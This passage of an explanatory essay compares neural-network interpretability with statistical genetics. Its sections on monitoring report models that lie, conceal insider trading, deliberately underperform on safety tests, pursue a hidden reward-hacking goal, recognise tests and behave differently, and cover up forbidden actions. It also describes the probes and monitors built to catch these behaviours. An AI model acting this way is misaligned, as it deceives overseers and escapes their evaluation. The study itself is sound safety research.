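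If this holds up, researchers could study the network's own parts, with no reconstruction error to explain. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and it conflicts with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that dictionary features were clearly more interpretable than neurons in their models. Cammarata and Tigges's group work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Even if every neuron had a clear description, researchers would still have to explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

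### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property from a model's activations without any account of how the model works. Researchers collect examples that have the property and examples that don't, such as deceptive and honest answers. They record the activations *a* at one layer for each example and fit a weighted sum:

score = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The probe flags an answer if its score is above a threshold. The score is a weighted sum, like a polygenic score, but with activations in place of allele counts. It also has the same weakness, because the probe will use anything correlated with the property in the training data. The weights fit one model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe, just as breeders have to keep re-estimating their marker effects.

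Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested how well deception probes work in new situations. They trained the probes on simple material, such as answers Llama-3.3-70B gave after being told to be honest or to lie, and tested them on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probability that the probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers.

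This is impressive for a weighted sum, but the researchers still considered it insufficient for a robust defence. One difficulty is that deception is presumably rare in ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Such a probe could help select conversations for closer inspection, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for accusing a model of deception.

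### When a probe detects a correlate

A probe can do well on familiar data without detecting the intended property at all. Suppose that researchers want to detect false statements, and that 90 percent of the false statements in their training data sound unusual, compared with 10 percent of the true ones. A probe that detects only whether a statement sounds unusual will then be right 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy on new data depends on whether the correlation still holds:

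| Test data | False statements that sound unusual | True statements that sound unusual | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Unusualness unrelated to truth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Common myths and surprising facts | 10% | 90% | 10% |

If the researchers hold back some of their original data and test the probe on it, they will get the reassuring 90 percent. The polygenic score for schooling has the same problem.

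Levinstein and Herrmann found a failure of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, but the probes generalised poorly to statements containing the word "not". A probe that had learned to detect falsehood should have handled the negations, but one that had learned which names and facts usually go together might not, because "Paris is not the capital of France" links the same two things as the true version.

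Conversely, a feature can influence behaviour but be useless for predicting it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had given the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher grades to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model had a feature that represented the reward models' biases. It was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format.

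Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. The features therefore helped cause the behaviour, but a monitor based on the main feature would have flagged every chat, whether or not the model was exploiting a bias at the time. Similarly, an allele that everyone carries explains none of the variance in a trait, however important the gene is.

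### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible approach, in which researchers train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This training requires many examples of activations paired with correct descriptions. No such dataset exists, so the researchers have to generate one.

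Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to describe activations without correct descriptions to learn from. They use two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and the researchers train both copies to make the reconstructions more accurate.

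They used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it in its answer. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Automated auditors were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned when they used these descriptions than when they used other methods.

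A good reconstruction shows that a description contains much of the information in the activation, but the description can still include false statements. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. A description also doesn't show how the model computed the information or whether the model used it. Showing that would take an intervention such as the swap of Texas for California.

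Another tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. For a single token, a Jacobian lists how small changes in an activation would change the output of later layers. The lens averages these lists over many tokens, so it measures average effects, as a GWAS does. Some tokens give very noisy estimates. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and then largely ignores the clusters that give poor results. This version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though it still uses only one linear formula per layer.

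### The change of priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus to research that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas turning activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

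Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe, and using experiments to measure progress.

Changes in the models also motivated the new priorities. Developers can monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but this works less well if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted. A partial answer soon may be more useful to them than a complete one that takes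 years.

Others are building similar monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Goodfire trained probes to detect this signal in real time. The association doesn't show that the signal helps cause the cheating, but a monitor can work without a causal link if the association is reliable.

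Some monitoring uses no activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude, after each response, briefly assesses whether the conversation involves a harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong, but since June 2026 the system has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anthropic uses it as one of several layers of defence, and each assessment includes a priority score that helps reviewers decide which conversations to read.

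## Where the comparison between genomes and networks holds and where it fails

A GWAS of height and an attribution graph may both use weighted sums, but the GWAS explains why some people are taller than others, while the graph is meant to explain how one model completed one sentence. Long before anyone tried to interpret a neural network, geneticists were arguing about the distinction between explaining differences among individuals and explaining how a single system works.

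### Lewontin's objection to analysing variance

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic statement of the problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if only one of them lays bricks while his partner prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar in the wall doesn't show who contributed more. Genes and environment work together in the second way, so it makes no sense to divide a single person's height between them.

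Geneticists avoid this difficulty by analysing deviations from the population average instead:

height − average = genetic deviation + environmental deviation + interaction + remainder

Lewontin objected that the result is "local", meaning that it depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains. Suppose plants of variety A grow to 60 cm in a cool greenhouse and 40 cm in a warm one, variety B does the reverse, and a grower has equal numbers of both.

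| Plants in the cool greenhouse | Average height of A | Average height of B | Variance due to variety | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 cm | 50 cm | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 58 cm | 42 cm | 64% | 36% |
| 100% | 60 cm | 40 cm | 100% | 0% |

The biology is the same in all three rows, but variety accounts for anything from none to all of the variance.

The method also can't detect a gene that is identical in everyone, however vital, because such a gene adds nothing to the variance. Low genetic variance may therefore mean that genes hardly affect a trait, or that everyone carries the same version of the genes that matter.

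Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, which lists the trait each genotype produces in each environment. He plotted one for fruit flies, using older data on the survival of larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many lines crossed, so the best chromosome at one temperature was not the best at another. He considered such measurements impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same human genotype in a variety of environments.

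He allowed one exception, which is when genetic and environmental effects simply add up. The differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment, so analysing variance does reveal how the causes work. He also accepted that the additive part of the variance can be used to predict how fast selection will change a population, as dairy breeders do.

The philosopher Robert Northcott later extended the argument, concluding that analysis of variance is a poor measure of a cause's strength. But Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, thinks Lewontin's examples blur the difference between a statistical effect and a measurable factor, and so hide how hard it is to get from one to the other.

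The objection shows that a share of variance does not measure a gene's importance. It is a weaker objection to using GWAS to decide where to look for causes, as researchers did with *BCL11A* and fetal haemoglobin.

### What would a network's population be?

A statistical study of a network needs variation, which researchers can get from different prompts, ablated copies of the network or separate training runs. Their choice affects what the study can detect.

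Treating prompts as the population brings back the problem Lewontin identified, that an analysis of variance misses causes that don't vary. Suppose a neuron adds 5 points to the correct answer's score on every prompt. Its contribution has no variance, and replacing its activation with the average changes nothing, but setting the activation to zero would remove all 5 points. A neuron that adds 1 point on half the prompts and nothing on the rest would look more important when measured by variance or by replacement with the average, though it contributes a tenth as much on average. A different set of prompts can also produce a different ranking of neurons. Naganna and colleagues saw this when they gave the same sums as digits, word problems and code.

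Comparing ablated copies of a network reveals the effect of the constant neuron. But the researcher chooses how often each part is missing, and that choice affects how much of the variance looks additive, as the two-part example for image classifiers showed.

Separate training runs seem closest to a population of people, since each produces a complete, working network. But geneticists can compare people's alleles because a given position on chromosome 2 is the same place in nearly everyone, while neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 512 neurons has 512 × 511 × … × 1 equivalent orderings. Researchers would have to match neurons by what they do before comparing them, and what neurons do is much of what researchers are trying to find out.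 Copies of one model that developers have trained further on different data would mostly avoid this problem, because they start with the same neurons in the same places.

Varying the prompt is a good way to find which parts of a network make it treat one input differently from another, while ablating parts is a good way to find which ones it needs. Comparing training runs could show which structures training reliably produces.

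### Which obstacles complete access removes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare interpretability researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell and the shape of every relevant molecule. Such complete access removes only some of the limits geneticists face. The table compares the main obstacles in the two fields.

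| Obstacle in genetics | Situation in neural networks |
|---|---|
| Weak effects need millions of people | Researchers can make as many runs as they can afford |
| A marker may stand in for the cause | Random ablation avoids this, but probes still rely on correlations |
| Chance and unmeasured environments add noise | The same input and the same random choices give essentially the same output |
| Nobody can test one genotype in many environments | The same weights can process any number of prompts |
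| Thousands of parts contribute | The obstacle remains |
| Effects may depend on combinations | The obstacle remains, though experiments can measure some combinations |
| The unit of analysis may be wrong | The problem is probably worse |

The fourth row means that researchers can directly measure a network's norm of reaction, at least for the prompts they try. Lewontin thought geneticists should study norms of reaction but could not obtain them for people.

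In psychiatry, larger samples tend to mean less accurate diagnosis, a problem that research on networks partly avoids. Cai, Dahl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The predicament of heritable confounders* that large studies rely on questionnaires and health records for diagnosis. These sources also reflect heritable differences unrelated to the disorder, so the GWAS finds some regions that are unrelated to it. Researchers can read the probability of a next token directly from a network, but they have to judge whether an answer is deceptive. A researcher who labels thousands of answers automatically could end up with a probe for whatever the labelling method detects rather than for deception.

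Access to a network's parts doesn't make it practical to test every combination of them. The 96 attention heads that Butler and colleagues studied together have 2⁹⁶ possible subsets, or about 8 × 10²⁸. At a million runs a second, testing them all would take more than 10¹⁵ years. Researchers have to assume that most combinations don't matter, or that the important ones follow a pattern, and these assumptions may be wrong.

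Choosing a unit is also harder for networks. A child inherits one allele or the other, so inheritance gives geneticists a natural unit of difference. A neuron is a unit because engineers designed networks that way, and a feature depends on the dictionary that researchers trained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision is a choice. An explanation good enough for steering a model may be too coarse to guarantee that the model is safe.

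The route from part to outcome is much shorter in a network, though. A genetic variant affects height through years of growth in many tissues, and nobody observes most of that process. A neuron's effect on the next token passes through a fixed number of layers, and researchers can record every step. This is a reason to expect mechanistic explanation to work better in networks than in genetics.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

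Genomes and trained networks are both products of many small changes that nobody planned individually. But natural selection keeps alleles with large harmful effects rare, which helps explain why GWAS mostly find weak effects. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, has no general mechanism for keeping a very useful component's effect small.

A GWAS examines the differences that remain between working genomes, whereas ablation removes parts of one working network. A laboratory experiment that disables genes would be a fairer comparison to ablation.

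Important components should therefore stand out more clearly than important genes do in a GWAS, though this is a conjecture. The arithmetic results fit it, since 1 to 1.5 percent of the neurons examined were enough for most of the performance. But they support it only weakly, because such figures depend heavily on the unit and the type of ablation.

Training can also spread an effect across many neurons for reasons unrelated to selection, so a network could look polygenic for a different reason than height does. Developers often use weight decay, which in its simplest form penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours many small contributions over a few large ones. Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal. Using one of them with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using all ten with weights of 0.1 has the same effect on the output and gives a penalty of only 10 × 0.1²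 = 0.1.

Lewontin noted a further effect of selection, which gradually uses up additive genetic variance, so that interactions make up more of what is left. Something similar should happen in training. For small changes δ to the weights:

change in error ≈ Σ*g*ᵢδᵢ + ½Σ*h*ᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here *g* is the slope of the error for each weight, and *h* describes how that slope changes as the weights change. The first sum contains the separate effects, and the second includes the interactions between pairs. Training pushes the slopes towards zero, so the first sum shrinks and the second remains.

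This parallel is an inference from the mathematics, and it applies only to small changes and to the average error over the training data. Removing a whole filter is a large change, and a filter can have a large effect of its own on one image even if its average effect across all images is close to zero. Developers also usually stop training large models before every slope reaches zero.

### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

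If a network does consist of many heuristics, can people understand it? *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* expects that they can. The post guesses that a single forward pass, the computation of one output, might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics. It distinguishes three degrees of success:

- A weak victory would explain individual forward passes.
- A medium victory would explain how the model handles a whole class of inputs, such as addition problems.
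- A strong victory would identify every heuristic in the model and how they all combine.

According to the post, any set of heuristics will do if it represents the computation correctly and completely, includes nothing unnecessary and makes sense to people, probably with help from AI. Researchers don't need to find one true set.

A critic in the comments objects that the last requirement doesn't follow from the others. Logic gates are simple, but people build complex computers from them. A basic gate turns two inputs, each 0 or 1, into one output, so a four-line table describes it completely. A processor has billions of gates, and nobody could tell from a list of them that it was running a spreadsheet.

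The critic suggests making the idea testable by adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics in earlier layers. Even this would not guarantee a short explanation. If each heuristic depended on four others in the layer before, tracing one output back through three layers would involve up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 heuristics. Tracing it back through ten layers could involve more than a million, unless many of the paths led to the same heuristics.

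The post's author replies that automated tools can interpret many of the parts, and that people probably won't need to understand many at once. That may be true of arithmetic, where the last step mostly adds up votes for different answers. In OthelloGPT, researchers could describe hundreds of neurons with short rules but had traced little of how the model works out the state of the board. The critic is right that readable parts don't ensure a readable whole. The post's author also warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so the evidence probably makes networks look simpler than they are.

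### When does a list of parts make sense?

Geneticists disagree in much the same way about lists of genes. Turkheimer's "gloomy prospect" is that the many small correlations between genes and behaviour will rarely add up to an explanation. According to an interview with Turkheimer, *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, Robert Plomin coined the phrase to dismiss the idea.

The philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues answered Turkheimer in *Gloomy Prospects and Roller Coasters* (2020) by separating two threats to a coherent explanation: heterogeneity, where different people have the same trait or disorder for different reasons, and complexity, where very many causes interact. Either alone could make a list of genes incoherent. *Explanation in Contexts of Causal Complexity*, a chapter on psychiatric genetics, draws a similar distinction and argues that both problems occur throughout medicine.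 An earlier paper by members of Craver's group, *The Coherence Problem* (2018), sketches four ways genes might contribute to a trait and concludes that genetic studies may help reveal mechanisms in only two.

Dozmorov, Cresswell and colleagues (2020) also tried to measure coherence, in *A method for estimating coherence of molecular mechanisms in major human disease and traits*. For each of 116 traits and diseases, they took the genes that GWAS had linked to it and compared how many known interactions the genes' proteins had with each other and with other proteins. They scaled the result so that randomly chosen genes would score about 0 and established biological pathways about 1.

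Coherence averaged 0.91 for metabolic diseases, 0.64 for psychiatric disorders and 0.41 for intelligence-related traits. Height also had low coherence. These averages seem to support Turkheimer about behaviour, but the ranking of diseases depends on the database. With another database of protein interactions, psychiatric disorders averaged 0.54 and metabolic diseases 0.47, though intelligence-related traits still had the lowest average. Biologists also know more about some proteins than others, so a low score may partly reflect missing data.

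The distinction between heterogeneity and complexity is useful for neural networks, although Craver's group doesn't discuss networks. Heterogeneity would mean that a model gives the same kind of answer through different mechanisms on different prompts. Researchers can remove it by studying one prompt at a time, as they do with attribution graphs, whereas a geneticist can't run a GWAS on one patient. But complexity remains even on a single prompt, and an explanation of the model's answer to one prompt may not apply to others.

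### Is mechanism the wrong goal?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers should aim for mechanistic explanation at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems with huge numbers of weak, non-linear connections. Scientists usually study such systems through their large-scale properties, as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule of air.

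They argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can easily hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They suspect that if such a short explanation were possible, the model itself could be far smaller. Shortening the explanation also leaves out rare cases that follow no simple rule, and failures in those cases are often the dangerous ones.

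Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and that the group performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single parts reveal little. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons and using these to monitor and change behaviour.

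The argument about length counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but not against a short explanation of a particular behaviour. For example, five waves were enough to explain most of what a 512-neuron network did in modular addition. The weather example also gives some support to mechanistic explanation, because modern forecasts rely on equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. These equations describe a mechanism at a larger scale than molecules, and the gene programs for red blood cells are similar. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. An explanation that covers 95 percent of a model's behaviour could miss the case that matters, just as a height score can miss a rare variant with a large effect.

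Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, takes a middle position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, partly because dictionaries of features still produce substantial errors and because networks compensate for damage, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. The team doesn't rule out success, but it regards this approach as one of several worth trying and wants to judge it by what it helps people do.

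Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test, then subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8 percent. The researchers only partly understood the model, but they still exposed a problem that the tests had missed. They acknowledge that changed behaviour in such experiments may be a side effect of the intervention.

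This is close to how dairy breeders work, and it has a similar weakness, because anything nobody measures can get worse, as fertility did in cows. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns of the same danger with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a test of such cases and fail on real deception.

Some researchers think that measuring progress by practical tasks gives up too much. One commenter on the post argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding evolution would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers must beat simple methods on a metric, work survives if it improves the metric, whether or not it adds to understanding. By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts,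 2025) argues that the field's success stories are multiplying fast. The pragmatic case is stronger for urgent safety problems, but it gives less reason to think that partial methods will eventually add up to a full explanation.

### What would count as an explanation?

The disagreement depends partly on what people mean by "explain". Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast statistical explanations with causal-mechanistic ones. In the statistical sense, *X* explains *Y* if knowing *X* changes the probability of *Y*. By that standard, every real GWAS association explains something, even if the variant is only a marker. A causal-mechanistic explanation has to follow the process from start to finish without gaps.

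They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Suppose a program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and gets 5,050. The formula 100 × 101 ÷ 2 gives the same answer but poorly explains how the program got there. Most of the tests described for arithmetic and Othello measure outputs, so on their own they can't rule out an explanation whose intermediate steps are wrong.

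Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from earlier work for intermediate steps. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if researchers can make the network mistake one thing for another by changing the pattern. A probe shows only that the information is present. Replacing the pattern for Texas with the one for California and getting "Sacramento" is evidence for all three. In genetics, a marker meets only the first criterion, while editing the *BCL11A* enhancer showed that the body uses the enhancer.

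Even a perfect account of the steps might be useless to people if the network relies on concepts they can't grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Their weak principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand most of what matters in such a system, and their strong principle holds that they can understand all of it. They present both as conjectures that the field depends on and don't argue that either is true.

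### Explanations too long for a person

An explanation might also be far too long to read, even if each part is comprehensible. If one forward pass, which produces a single token, involved a million heuristics, a person who spent a minute on each would need more than eight working years to read the explanation. An AI system could go through the list quickly and might use it to predict the model's behaviour, find the heuristics behind a mistake or choose what to edit.

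It is less clear whether people would then understand the model. Amodei notes that AI systems have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions and gain no biological insight from them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives predictions without reasons to an oracle, which people can trust only because of its record. If an AI system read a million-part explanation and reported that a model is safe, its users would likewise have only its record as a reason to trust it.

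A long explanation would still have an advantage over a bare prediction, because people could check parts of it. They could pick heuristics at random, predict the effect of switching each one off, and test the prediction. This would reveal many errors, though probably not those confined to rare situations. It would also help guard against a system that gave misleading explanations, whether by mistake or on purpose.

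AI systems might also find shorter explanations that people have missed, such as groups of heuristics that work together like gene programs. They can do this only if the computation contains regularities. If a network has stored thousands of unrelated exceptions, neither people nor AI systems can shorten the list without leaving some out.
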